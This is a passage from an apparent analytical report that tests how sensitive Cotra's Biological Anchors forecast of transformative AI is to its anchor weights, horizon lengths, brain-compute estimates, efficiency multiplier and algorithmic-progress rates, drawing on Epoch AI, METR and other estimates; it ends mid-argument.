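If one anchor were certainly right, the forecast would reach 50% in the year a developer could first afford that anchor's median requirement. The table gives that year for each anchor, and the share of its distribution that a developer could afford by each of three dates.

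| Anchor | Weight | Median year alone | Affordable by 2030 | By 2052 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 2029 | 55% | 95% | over 99% |
| Short horizon | 20% | 2037 | 26% | 81% | 97% |
| Genome | 10% | 2044 | 10% | 68% | 93% |
| Medium horizon | 30% | 2044 | 7% | 61% | 89% |
| Long horizon | 15% | 2063 | 1% | 36% | 72% |
| Evolution | 10% | 2078 | under 1% | 14% | 53% |
| None of these | 10% | not this century | 0% | 0% | 0% |

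The calculation uses the baseline budget. Better algorithms halve the compute requirement every two years for the medium-horizon, long-horizon and evolution anchors, and every three years for the others. They can reduce it by at most two orders of magnitude for the lifetime and short-horizon anchors, three for genome and medium horizon, four for long horizon and five for evolution.

The percentages also depend on the shape of each distribution. As a simple approximation of the notebook's output, this section gives each anchor a normal distribution in OOM around its published median, with a standard deviation of four OOM. With Cotra's weights, this gives 11% by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 76% by 2100. Epoch AI gives about 8%, 47% and 78% for the full model, and its 2050 figure is one point higher than Hadshar's. The approximation's 2030 figure is too high partly because it leaves out Cotra's cut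 at the low end. It also reaches 50% in 2050, about two years before the full model, so it is better for estimating how far a change moves the median than for dating the median itself.

Putting all the weight on one anchor gives medians that span 49 years, depending on the anchor. The genome and medium-horizon anchors give the same year even though their requirements differ by a factor of ten, because the medium-horizon requirement falls faster. The evolution anchor's median requirement becomes affordable in 2078, just as hardware reaches its ceiling, so even a slightly higher requirement would not become affordable this century.

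### The median of a mixture

From the least to the most demanding anchor, the cumulative weights are 5%, 25%, 35%, 65%, 80% and 90%. The total reaches 50% halfway through the medium-horizon anchor's share, so if the distributions didn't overlap, the overall median would be the medium-horizon median. Moving weight between two anchors above the medium-horizon one wouldn't change the overall median, but moving weight from an anchor above it to one below it would lower the median.

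The distributions do overlap, so the effect is a matter of degree. Each anchor contributes its weight times its affordable share. If you move an amount of weight Δ from anchor j to anchor k, the probability for a given year changes by:

ΔP = Δ × (G_k − G_j)

G is the affordable share in that year. Near the median, the overall probability rises by about 1.3 percentage points a year, so dividing ΔP by 1.3 gives the shift in years.

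If all of the evolution anchor's 10% weight moves to the long-horizon anchor, the probability of transformative AI by 2052 rises by 2.2 points and the median moves about a year and a half earlier. By 2052, 14% of the evolution anchor's distribution is affordable, compared with 36% of the long-horizon anchor's, and 10% of that difference is 2.2 points.

If you move the same 10% to the short-horizon anchor instead, the difference in shares is 67 points, so the probability rises by 6.7 points. The median moves about five years earlier, from 2052 to 2047. The effect is three times as large when the weight moves from one side of the median to the other.

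Shifting weight between nearby anchors matters even less. Moving the genome anchor's 10% to the medium-horizon anchor delays the median by only about six months. A reader might make this change because, like Cotra, they doubt that researchers could soon design a network with as few parameters as the genome has bytes. She points out that if a mouse-sized genome were enough, training a model to learn new video games would cost only about $2.25 million, yet nobody had managed it.

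Epoch AI lists Cotra's weights for the short and long horizons the other way round, which gives the long horizon five more percentage points. By the same formula, this should delay the median by nearly two years, but Epoch AI still reports a median of 2052. Its probabilities therefore probably come from Cotra's original run, not from the weights it lists.

### The early and late years

Some changes barely affect the median but make a large difference to the probability for 2030 or 2100.

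Per unit of weight, the lifetime anchor has the most influence on the early years. Doubling its weight from 5% to 10%, with the difference taken from the medium-horizon anchor, raises the probability for 2030 by about 2.4 percentage points, a large increase on the published 8%. The same change adds only 1.7 points to the 50% probability for 2052 and about half a point to the probability for 2100.

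The short-horizon anchor still contributes more to the 2030 total than the lifetime anchor does, because it has four times the weight. In the stand-in, the short-horizon anchor provides about five of the 11 points and the lifetime anchor fewer than three. So you need a view on both anchors to decide whether a forecast for 2030 is reasonable.

Cotra gives the lifetime anchor little weight, partly because it implies a large chance that $30 million to $1 billion would have been enough to train a transformative model in 2020, and several companies could have afforded that. She cuts off the low end of the distributions for the same reason. She also notes that AlphaStar had trained on about 10,000 human lifetimes of experience, which counts against the idea that 2020 methods learn about as efficiently as people.

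The probability for 2100 depends mostly on the evolution anchor and the 10% given to none of the anchors. The stand-in puts that probability at about 76%. Of the missing 24 points, ten come from the 10% given to none of the anchors, almost five from the evolution anchor and four from the long-horizon anchor. The three cheapest anchors are almost fully affordable by then, so moving weight among them changes very little.

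Cotra thinks a residual closer to 25% would be defensible, but she doesn't see how someone would defend 50% or more. Part of her argument is that AI systems already do well at tasks such as recognising objects, using far less computation than evolution needed to produce the same ability. AlphaStar's whole training run used less computation than she estimates animal brains perform in one second.

Raising the residual to 25% reduces every other weight by a sixth. The probability for 2100 falls from 78% to 65%, and the median moves about nine years later, to around 2061. Moving the entire evolution weight to the short horizon produces a smaller shift. With a residual of 50%, the forecast would have no median year, because the probability could never rise above 50%.

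Cotra allows for even more disagreement about the total weight on the long-horizon anchor and the anchors that require less compute. She puts it at about 80% but can see someone choosing closer to a third. If the weight removed from these anchors all goes to the evolution anchor, the median moves about 20 years later, to the early 2070s. If it goes to the residual instead, the probability of transformative AI by 2100 is only about 35%. A sceptic's median therefore depends heavily on whether they think the evolution anchor is right or also too low.

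### Do the high and low anchors cancel?

In February 2026 Scott Alexander argued in Astral Codex Ten that none of the disputes over the anchors matters very much. He wrote that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, so keeping only the most plausible one, with a horizon of hours to days, barely changes the estimate.

That is true for the median only if the residual stays at 10%. With the other 90% on the medium-horizon anchor, the stand-in gives a median of 2048 instead of 2050. The probability by 2030 falls from 11% to 7%, and the probability by 2100 rises from 76% to 80%. If you also drop the residual, the median moves to 2044.

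Cotra's weights happen to be balanced around the medium-horizon anchor. The three anchors below it carry 35%, and so do the two above it together with the residual. At 2052, the three lower anchors add about 6.5 points compared with giving their weight to the medium horizon, and the two higher ones subtract about 8.4, for a net reduction of under two points.

The cancellation also survives some large changes to the weights:

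| Weights on the anchors (residual stays at 10%) | Median year in the stand-in |
|---|---|
| Cotra's weights | 2050 |
| 15% on each of the six | 2050 |
| Medium horizon only | 2048 |
| Evolution removed, the rest scaled up | 2046 |
| Short horizon removed, the rest scaled up | 2054 |
| Both of these removed, the rest scaled up | 2050 |
| Short horizon only | 2038 |
| Long horizon only | 2067 |

The anchors no longer cancel out when a change affects only one side. Alexander also says that AI systems' progress on longer tasks has ruled out the anchor with a horizon of seconds, and removing that anchor alone delays the median by more than four years. Removing the evolution anchor as well returns the median to where it started, so his conclusion holds only for someone who doubts the anchors at both ends about equally.

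He also argues that the differences between the horizon anchors hardly matter when the whole gap is about 12 orders of magnitude. That seems wrong to me when choosing between them, since the short and long horizons alone give medians 29 years apart in the table.

 The choice of anchor matters a great deal, and only the average is stable.

This stability comes partly from the method, because each distribution is so wide that even anchors with very different medians overlap, which limits the effect of changing the weights. The even balance around the medium horizon looks more like luck, because nothing in Cotra's procedure makes the two sides equal. She first judged how likely it was that the evolution anchor or one requiring less compute would work (90%), and then did the same for the long-horizon anchor (80%). After weighting the four anchors that require the least compute, she gave what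 was left to the long-horizon and evolution anchors.

The balance is also not evidence that the middle is in the right place. Alexander leaves open whether the average came close to the truth because the model worked as intended or because of luck. Averaging protects the forecast against one badly chosen anchor, but not against an error that several anchors share. For example, the lifetime, genome and three neural network anchors all rely on the same estimate of the brain's computing speed, so if that estimate is too low, all five requirements are too low.

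### Revising the evolution anchor

Critics have paid particular attention to the evolution anchor. Cotra gets its 10⁴¹ FLOP by multiplying about 10¹⁶ seconds since the first neurons by a typical population of 10²¹ animals, each performing about 10⁴ FLOP per second, which is her guess for a nematode (a tiny worm). In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt collected the main objections and estimated how much each would change the anchor.

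Several critics object that Cotra counts only the computation inside nervous systems, although a simulation of evolution would also have to compute the animals' environment. The added computation depends on how detailed that environment must be. Nuño Sempere suggested the video game Minecraft and present-day atmospheric models as reference points. Ahuja and Schmidt calculate that running the hardware used for either one for a billion years would add at most about 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which is negligible next to 10⁴¹ FLOP. The blogger Meandering moose instead imagined simulating life and its surroundings atom by atom, which would take 10⁶⁰ FLOP.

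Ege Erdil started from the energy the Earth receives from the Sun rather than from simulation. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, so an energy budget limits the amount of computation. After rough deductions for inefficiency and for energy that evolution never used, he arrived at 10⁴⁵ FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt replaced the theoretical minimum with the energy efficiency of the human brain, which gives 6 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP, or of the whole human body, which gives 2 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP. They prefer the lower figure and treat it as an upper bound, though they caution that it probably leaves out the computation needed to simulate an environment.

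Another objection is that only planets where intelligence evolved have anyone to study its history, so Earth may have been lucky and needed far less computation than a typical planet would. Erdil estimated that correcting for this could add as much as six OOM. He also argued that no correction is needed if the abilities that matter all appeared within the last ten million years.

| Revised evolution median | Change in the overall median | Change in the probability for 2100 |
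|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP | about 4 months earlier | +0.7 points |
| 10⁴⁵ FLOP | about 1 year later | −3.5 points |
| 10⁴⁷ FLOP | about 1 year later | −4.6 points |
| 10⁶⁰ FLOP | about 1 year later | −5.3 points |

The delay levels off at about a year because the evolution anchor contributes only 1.4 percentage points to the probability for 2052. Once a revision has removed those points, raising the requirement further doesn't lower the probability. The limit is probably a little higher in Cotra's model, since her evolution distribution has a longer lower tail than the stand-in.

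Changing the evolution anchor's weight affects the forecast more than changing its compute requirement. Hobbhahn, who considers evolutionary algorithms inefficient, cuts the weight from 10% to 3%. That cut alone makes the median about one year earlier if the seven percentage points go to the long-horizon anchor, and about three and a half years earlier if they go to the short-horizon anchor.

The requirement matters much more to anyone who uses the evolution anchor as an upper limit. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky values the method for the limits it puts on the date. For a reader who puts all weight on the evolution anchor and sets aside no residual, the chance that the computation becomes affordable by 2100 is 53% with Cotra's figure, 60% with Ahuja and Schmidt's, and 18% with Erdil's 10⁴⁵ FLOP.

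## Changing the horizon length and the efficiency multiplier

A tenfold increase in the horizon length raises a neural network anchor's requirement tenfold. A tenfold increase in the efficiency multiplier raises it about 63-fold, because a bigger network also needs more data. The years and multiples in this section are this report's own calculations unless the text names a source.

### The formula and its exponents

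The neural network anchors all use Cotra's training formula:

training FLOP = F × H × K·P^α

F is the running speed, H the horizon length and P the parameter count, with K at 1,700 and α at 0.8.

F also acts through P. At 30 FLOP per parameter per second, P is F/30, and substituting this gives:

training FLOP = K × H × F^(1+α) / 30^α

The exponent on F is therefore 1.8, which Cotra rounds to two.

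The ratio of 30 FLOP per parameter per second is also an input, though few people argue about it. Cotra's assumptions allow ratios from 0.1 to 1,000, which give 10¹⁷ to 10¹³ parameters at the same F. Some newer designs use only a fraction of their parameters on each input, which lowers the ratio. If the right ratio were 3 instead of 30, the model would have ten times as many parameters and the requirement would rise by 0.8 OOM.

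The formula is more reliable for changes than for levels. The table compares Cotra's reported medians with the product of her central values.

| Horizon class | Range | Middle of the range | Reported median (FLOP) | Central values multiplied (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 second to 17 minutes | 32 seconds | 10³¹ | 2 × 10³² |
| Medium | 17 minutes to 12 days | 8.8 hours | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2 × 10³⁵ |
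| Long | 12 days to 32 years | 1 year | 10³⁸ | 2 × 10³⁸ |

Some mismatch is normal, because the notebook multiplies whole distributions, and the median of a product needn't equal the product of the medians. The 3.5 OOM gap between the reported medians is harder to explain, since the horizons differ by only 3 OOM. Epoch AI's versions of these medians are about 2.5 OOM apart, so rounding is the most likely cause. Half an OOM corresponds to a year or two at the rates that apply before the mid-2050s.

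### From horizon classes to years

Within each class, every OOM of horizon length is equally likely. Moving from one class to the next, or from the bottom of a class to its top, adds three OOM. Covering that increase takes about 8 years while spending is still growing quickly and about 13 years once spending has reached its ceiling.

Taken alone, the short-, medium- and long-horizon anchors give medians of 2037, 2044 and 2063. The first gap is only seven years, partly because Cotra expects algorithms to improve faster for the medium-horizon anchor than for the short-horizon one. The second gap is 19 years. By those later years, spending has already reached its ceiling, and around 2052 the long-horizon anchor uses up the four orders of magnitude of algorithmic improvement that Cotra allows it.

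A long horizon could also cause a delay that the forecast leaves out, because it counts the FLOP in a training run but not how long the run lasts. Cotra told Filan that developers can often process 100 million data points in about 1,000 steps by handling 100,000 at once. But if each data point takes a subjective year, 1,000 steps take 1,000 years at human speed, and the AI being trained would have to run a thousand times faster than a person to finish in one year. Cotra thought this was probably manageable for the anchors with lower requirements but was unsure about the long-horizon and evolution anchors.

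### What sets the horizon

A long horizon differs from a noisy learning signal, although machine learning researchers tend to call both "noise". In the interview with Filan, Cotra gives an example of each. A model that labels images and finds out only half the time whether it was right has a noisy signal. It needs more images, but it can process them all at once. A robot that has to walk to the kitchen, boil the coffee and pour it before anyone can tell whether it succeeded has a long horizon. The signal at the end may be perfect, but each data point requires the whole sequence. Cotra was willing to assume that existing tasks already contain a typical amount of noise, but not that they have typical horizons, which had grown from about seven seconds in the Atari games of 2015 to between five and ten minutes in the strategy games of 2020.

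Cotra's case for a long horizon starts with how much data current training methods need. OpenAI's 2020 language model, GPT-3, trained on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), which would take a person about 3,000 years to read. She still judged it much less useful than a person for virtually all language-based jobs. A transformative model would probably have to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do, and she doubts that researchers can write such a learning procedure by hand. Training would have to produce it, which is called meta-learning. Natural selection produced such a procedure over generations that lasted months or years, so her default is a horizon of that length.

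She then gives several ways around it. Overseers can reward a promising step long before the result is known, as adults praise a child for doing homework. Developers can break a long decision into short steps of reasoning and train the model on those. A skill learned on small problems may carry over to large ones, as the rules of arithmetic do. Some long-range skills may be simple enough to learn from very few examples. OpenAI's system for the strategy game Dota learned to play well with a horizon of about two minutes, although a game lasts around 20 minutes, because its skill in combat made up for mediocre strategy.

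Cotra thinks it highly plausible that such methods could cut a natural horizon of several months by two or three orders of magnitude, which would bring it into the medium class. Reaching the short class would take a cut of five or six. She also expects the methods to work better in 2030 or 2040 than in 2020, and says a more accurate model would make short horizons more probable over time, whereas the published forecast keeps the probabilities fixed.

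Any real training run mixes skills with different horizons, and the average horizon depends heavily on the mix. If 1% of the data must be year-long attempts and the rest is very short, the average is almost four days, well inside the medium class. If the share is 10%, the average is more than five weeks, which falls in the long class.

Cotra also tries a version in which the amount of data falls steadily as the horizon grows. A fraction q of the data goes to the shortest skills, the same fraction of what remains goes to skills with horizons ten times longer, and so on up to 32 years. Nobody has measured q. The effective horizon is about 4.4 years if q is 0.2, about 25 days if it is 0.5, and 15 minutes if it is 0.8. The longest and shortest of these are more than five orders of magnitude apart.

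This is why the horizon length is harder to check than prices and budgets. Two people can agree on every fact about current training runs and still disagree about it by five orders of magnitude, because they expect different amounts of skill to transfer from short tasks to long ones. Cotra found that differing intuitions on this point were an important reason the people she talked to disagreed about timelines.

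### The brain estimate

F comes from two guesses multiplied together: how fast the brain computes, and how much more computation an artificial network needs to match it.

For the brain's computation, Cotra relied on Joe Carlsmith's investigation for Open Philanthropy, which drew on more than 30 experts and four estimation methods. The central figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second follows from a simple count. Cotra notes that the brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, each firing between 0.1 and 2 times a second, and she told Filan that each firing counts as one to ten FLOP. Multiplying the low ends gives 10¹³ FLOP per second, and the high ends give 2 × 10¹⁶. She describes the uncertainty as a couple of orders of magnitude.

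Cotra answers the usual objection, that this count misses a lot of computation inside neurons, by noting that the brain has about a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses. The processing inside a neuron would therefore have to take more than a thousand times as much computation as a synapse firing before it dominated the total. If it took 10,000 times as much, the brain estimate would rise about tenfold. Carlsmith looked into many possible sources of extra computation and considered most of them not too plausible. Cotra accepts his conclusions but expects other people to differ a lot, depending on how mysterious they think the brain is.

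### The efficiency multiplier

The baseline multiplier of ten combines two adjustments. Cotra explained to Filan that a transformative model doesn't need every ability a person has, which might save one order of magnitude. But the things people build tend to be a couple of orders of magnitude worse than their natural counterparts, which leaves a net increase of one.

The evidence for the second adjustment comes from comparisons between technology and biology. Eyes capture more detail than cameras and cost less to make. Solar panels convert sunlight more efficiently than leaves but are far more expensive to manufacture, so whether technology or biology does better depends on what one measures. Cotra cites a brief investigation by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, which found that human artifacts tend to be one to three orders of magnitude worse than their biological counterparts in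 energy consumption and three to five worse in manufacturing cost. She treats the brain's running speed as more like energy consumption, and the computation of a whole lifetime as more like manufacturing. This is one reason the lifetime anchor has a factor of 1,000 while the others have a factor of ten.

Taking Christiano's range for energy and subtracting the one OOM saved gives a multiplier between 1 and 100. The basis for this influential number is thin, because cameras and leaves are weak evidence of how efficiently a neural network computes, and the saving of one OOM is a judgement unsupported by measurement. As a rough check, Cotra notes that her framework implies the models of 2020 should be substantially less capable than mice and somewhat more capable than bees, which didn't seem obviously wrong to her. The check is limited, though, because few people would agree on how to compare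 a language model with a bee.

The multiplier affects the three neural network anchors most and the genome anchor less. The evolution anchor doesn't use F, but Cotra bases its distribution partly on the same estimate of how artificial architectures compare with brains, so editing that estimate in the notebook can also move the evolution anchor.

The estimate of the brain's computing speed affects more of the forecast than the efficiency multiplier does, because it also sets the lifetime requirement. Cotra told Filan that the brain's computing speed was the most important parameter to get right and the horizon length the second most important. That ranking fits the formula when both change by the same factor, though the horizon length has a much wider range.

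The next table uses the stand-in from the section on weights and keeps the weights, the evolution anchor and the genome anchor's horizon fixed.

| Change | Neural network anchors | Genome anchor | Shift in the median year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizons ten times shorter | −1 OOM | none | 4 years earlier |
| Horizons ten times longer | +1 OOM | none | 5 years later |
| Multiplier of 1 instead of 10 | −1.8 OOM | −1 OOM | 7 years earlier |
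| Multiplier of 100 | +1.8 OOM | +1 OOM | 10 years later |
| Brain estimate of 10¹³ FLOP per second | −3.6 OOM | −2 OOM | 11 or 12 years earlier |
| Brain estimate of 10¹⁷ FLOP per second | +3.6 OOM | +2 OOM | 21 years later |

Raising a single requirement by 1.8 OOM would delay the date it becomes affordable by about five years if spending has not yet reached its ceiling, and by nearly eight years if it has. The mixture moves by up to ten years because the medium-horizon anchor, which matters most near the median, has no algorithmic improvement left by the late 2040s. If the evolution anchor also moved with the multiplier, the ten-year shift would grow by less than a year. The stand-in also leaves out Cotra's cut at the low end, so the largest shift towards earlier dates is probably a little too big.

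### If data grows in proportion to parameters

Cotra's exponent of 0.8 predates DeepMind's 2022 experiments with a language model called Chinchilla. Those experiments indicated that training data should grow in proportion to the number of parameters, at roughly 20 tokens per parameter, which corresponds to an exponent of 1 rather than 0.8.

This change also requires replacing K. Her formula gives about two data points per parameter for a model with 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. Using 20 per parameter instead raises the requirement about ninefold and moves the stand-in median roughly four years later. The genome anchor barely changes, because its model is much smaller and her formula already gives 28 data points per parameter at that size.

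If α goes to 1 while K stays at 1,700, every model needs 1,700 data points per parameter. The neural network requirements then rise by 2.9 orders of magnitude, and the median moves about 17 years later. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter, so a ratio of 1,700 can't be right even as a rough guide to existing models.

The new exponent also makes the forecast more sensitive to the multiplier, since a tenfold increase in F now raises the requirement a hundredfold. This adds about a year to the effect of a tenfold increase in the multiplier.

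The Chinchilla ratio may not carry over to longer horizons. It describes how to reach a given performance in predicting text with the least compute, and in that task every token is a data point. Nobody has shown that a model needs 20 attempts per parameter when each attempt lasts a day.

### Do measured task horizons settle the question?

In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander argues against the shortest horizon class because existing systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds and are progressing through tasks that take hours. He also doubts that horizons of years are necessary, since most projects take less than a year or can be divided into parts that do. Employees who stay at an AI lab for under a year still do valuable work.

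His evidence comes from METR, which tests AI systems on about 230 tasks, mostly in software and research. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to complete it, which METR measures or estimates. A model usually tries each task eight times, and METR fits a curve relating the model's success rate to task length. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes 50%. In March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the longest time horizon, at 11 hours and 59 minutes.

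METR attaches large caveats to figures this high. None of its tasks is longer than 30 hours, and the confidence intervals often extend a factor of two in both directions. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cuts the Opus 4.6 figure to 7 hours and 11 minutes. Errors in the task lengths may also inflate the leading models' horizons. METR roughly estimates that correcting these errors would reduce those horizons by about 30%, but it can't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

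These caveats are too small to undermine Alexander's argument against the short class. Even a 60% reduction would leave nearly five hours, far above the class's upper limit of 17 minutes. The argument's weakness is that METR measures what a trained model can complete, whereas Cotra's horizon is the experience needed per learning signal during training.

A model can have a short horizon in Cotra's sense and a long one in METR's. Her short-horizon hypothesis predicts this combination, because it assumes that a model that has learned to predict can learn to do longer tasks with little further training. If a system trained mainly on prediction completed tasks that take people 12 hours, that would be evidence for the hypothesis.

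Alexander's inference holds if long tasks require training with equally long horizons. To establish that, one would need to know how developers trained the systems METR tested, including how long each attempt ran before it earned a reward and what share of the computation went to long attempts. METR's tests measure neither, because they start from the finished model. A better test would train similar models on tasks of different lengths and record the computation each needs to reach the same success rate. If tasks ten times longer took ten times the computation, task length would be a fair substitute for H. If the computation hardly rose, the effective horizon would be short even for long tasks.

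Even for a known training run, the horizon isn't always obvious. GPT-3 learned by predicting one token at a time, which suggests a horizon of about a third of a second. But it could read up to 2,048 tokens before each prediction, which suggests a horizon of about 11 minutes at a person's reading speed. The two estimates differ by more than three orders of magnitude, as much as a whole horizon class spans.

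The absence of TAI counts against part of the short class because effective compute has already passed the low end of its distribution. Astral Codex Ten puts GPT-3's training at about 10²³ FLOP and the growth of effective compute since then at 10.7-fold a year. Six years at that rate gives roughly 1.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2026. In the stand-in, only about a third of the short-horizon distribution lies below that amount. The share would be smaller in Cotra's version, which has already discounted the low end.

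Alexander also reports a guess by the AI Futures team that serious recursive self-improvement would require a time horizon of a few weeks to a few months. He concludes that all three of Cotra's horizons were off by at least an order of magnitude, but he treats her classes as single points. The guessed range falls inside her long class, which begins at 12 days, and three months is only a factor of four below that class's one-year midpoint. He warns that the team's guess might correspond to a very different number on METR's scale.

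METR's results can move the forecast later or earlier, depending on the interpretation. Dropping the short-horizon anchor delays the stand-in median to 2054. Taking the same results as evidence that short-horizon training is enough, and moving all the neural network weight to that anchor, brings the median forward to about 2041.

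## Changing the rate of algorithmic progress and its ceiling

The anchors and the horizon length determine how much computation training would take with 2020 algorithms. Each anchor also has a halving time and a ceiling, which determine how much algorithmic progress has reduced that amount by a given year. In the examples below, changing only one of these two inputs moves the median by at most two years, but changing both moves it by 13 to 15 years. Medians and unit conversions in this section are this report's own calculations unless the text names a source.

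### Where Cotra's values come from

Cotra wrote, in a passage quoted by Astral Codex Ten, that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends". She had spent less time on this component than on the other three main components of her model.

Cotra's main source was Hernandez and Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). They took six image classifiers from 2012 to 2019, trained each one until it matched the 2012 model AlexNet on ImageNet, and recorded the computation this took. The 2019 model needed about 1/44 as much computation as AlexNet, a halving roughly every 16 months. They also found that commercial software for a standard set of optimisation problems had halved its solving time on fixed hardware every 13 months for 21 years.

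Cotra's other source was Grace's 2013 survey of progress in six domains, which Cotra took second-hand from Paul Christiano. He thought the survey fitted halving times of 13 to 36 months. Hernandez and Brown report that Grace suggested treating her figures as optimistic, because people notice problems on which progress is fast and because problems with good measures probably improve faster.

Cotra then used her judgement to lengthen the halving times. Image classification is a narrow task with a clear benchmark that many researchers can work on directly. Researchers can't work directly on a transformative model, so they have to make progress on proxies, and halving the requirement might take separate advances in vision, language and motor control. She saw "massive room for judgment" in these adjustments and expected many readers to change her values. Daniel Kokotajlo later offered an argument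 for shorter halving times, that efficiency on existing benchmarks doesn't capture entirely new capabilities.

| Anchor | Halving time | Ceiling | Ceiling reached at Cotra's rate | Ceiling reached at 3x a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 3.5 years | 2 OOM | 2048 | 2029 |
| Short horizon | 3 years | 2 OOM | 2045 | 2029 |
| Genome | 3 years | 3 OOM | 2055 | 2031 |
| Medium horizon | 2 years | 3 OOM | 2045 | 2031 |
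| Long horizon | 2 years | 4 OOM | 2052 | 2033 |
| Evolution | 2 years | 5 OOM | 2058 | 2035 |

The last two columns measure progress from 2025, when the spreadsheet's halving times take effect. Cotra describes the ceilings as room for improvement over the 2020 level, so any gains between 2020 and 2025 should use up part of that room.

### Later estimates

Almost every later estimate is faster than Cotra's. Erdil and Besiroglu re-examined computer vision in 2022 and found that the computation needed for a given level of performance halved every nine months. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that the computation needed for pretraining, again for a given level of performance, fell by about 3x a year between 2012 and 2023. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also estimates 3x a year, based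 on the falling price of running models of a given ability, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. The agreement is reassuring, though the price of running a model is different from the computation needed to train it.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around a problem that limits most of this work, which is that benchmarks stop being informative within a year or two. They fitted one capability scale to 179 models and 38 benchmarks, and then related capability to training computation:

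C = k · ln F + b

In the equation C = k ln F + b, C is a model's capability, F is its training FLOP, and b is the quality of its algorithms. The slope k measures how much capability increases with extra computation. Estimates from three families of Llama models, each family trained with a single recipe, give an average k of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computation needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

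The result depends heavily on k. Two of the Llama families give 4x and 5x a year. The third gives 20x because its slope is lower, which means that computation contributed less and algorithms must have contributed more. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the third family but had no strong reason to exclude it. Their full range is 1x to 50x.

The highest figures come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on AI risk. For each capability level, the analysis fits a line over time through the models that set a new record for reaching that level with the least computation. The median slope is a 16x reduction in computation per year, and a weighted average is about 60x.

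In February 2026 Anson Ho, who led two of these studies, reviewed the literature in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. He guessed that algorithmic progress across all training stages is about 10x a year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x, and said that his guess might change from day to day.

Three other recent studies give much lower estimates. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, rebuilt the gains of 2012 to 2023 from individual innovations and got about 2.1x a year. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models on the published recipes and text collections of 2019 to 2025 and got 1.57x a year. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes a gain of only 7.5x over its sample period to algorithmic progress that developers share, while computation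 at the frontier grew almost 5,000-fold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the growth of the largest training runs at about 5x a year. At that pace a 5,000-fold increase takes a little over five years, so the shared gain would be roughly 1.5x a year, close to the 1.41x that Cotra assumed for the medium-horizon anchor.

The table enters each rate in the hand calculation from 2025 onwards, with no ceiling.

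| Estimate | Fall in computation per year | Halving time | Median with no ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline of the hand calculation | 1.26x | 3 years | 2052 |
| *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* | about 1.5x (derived above) | 22 months | 2046 |
| Patel and Han | 1.57x | 18 months | 2044 |
| Hernandez and Brown | 1.7x | 16 months | 2043 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1x | 11 months | 2040 |
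| Erdil and Besiroglu | 2.5x | 9 months | 2038 |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | about 3x | 8 months | 2037 |
| Ho and colleagues | about 6x | 5 months | 2033 |
| Epoch AI, best guess | about 10x | 4 months | 2032 |
| MIRI | 16x to 60x | 2 to 3 months | 2029 to 2031 |

### Why the estimates differ

Estimates differ partly because they measure different things. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* distinguishes between how quickly later developers can match an existing capability with less computation and how much algorithmic improvements advance the frontier.

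Cotra's input concerns progress toward new capabilities, because nobody has trained a transformative model yet. Catching up to an existing model can take much less computation, because a developer can use distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a large one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the original model's capabilities for 3% of its training computation. There will be no more capable model to distill when the first transformative model is trained, so a catch-up rate is the wrong input.

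The catch-up rate is also uncertain. MIRI's estimates range from 2x to about 30,000x a year, depending on the capability level. A commenter who considered the method unreliable suspected that the result depended on two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Excluding them lowered the weighted average from 57x to 44x but did not change the median of 16x. The commenter still expected the computation needed for one capability level to fall about 13-fold in the following year, so the disagreement was smaller than it first appeared.

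Alexander's essay in Astral Codex Ten suggests instead that Cotra's figure is low because matching AlexNet was an easy task, on which researchers had already found the easiest improvements, whereas frontier AI is a hard task with plenty of room left for improvement. The newer evidence doesn't clearly support this. In MIRI's results, the two lowest capability levels show gains of 16x and 70x a year, while the three highest levels with a fitted slope show 2x, 11x and 6x, although each of those three slopes is based on only two or three models. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* finds the largest gains well below the frontier, where the computation needed for modest capabilities fell by up to 8,000x. Those figures include gains from developers catching up, so they don't refute Alexander's explanation, but they are some evidence against it.

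The gain from algorithmic progress also depends on the size of the training run. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with and without the main innovations of the period, and found that most of these reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two each. The big exception was replacing LSTMs, an older type of network, with the Transformer, the architecture behind current language models. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale, from 7.9x at a modest performance target to 29x at a harder one. Extrapolated to about 10²² FLOP, the trend level for notable models in 2023, the total gain was 3,360x, made up of factors of 352x from the change of architecture, 3.7x from a better balance between model size and data, and 2.6x from everything else.

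This extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude, which Epoch AI calls heroic. But if the pattern holds, entering 3x a year in Cotra's model causes two problems.

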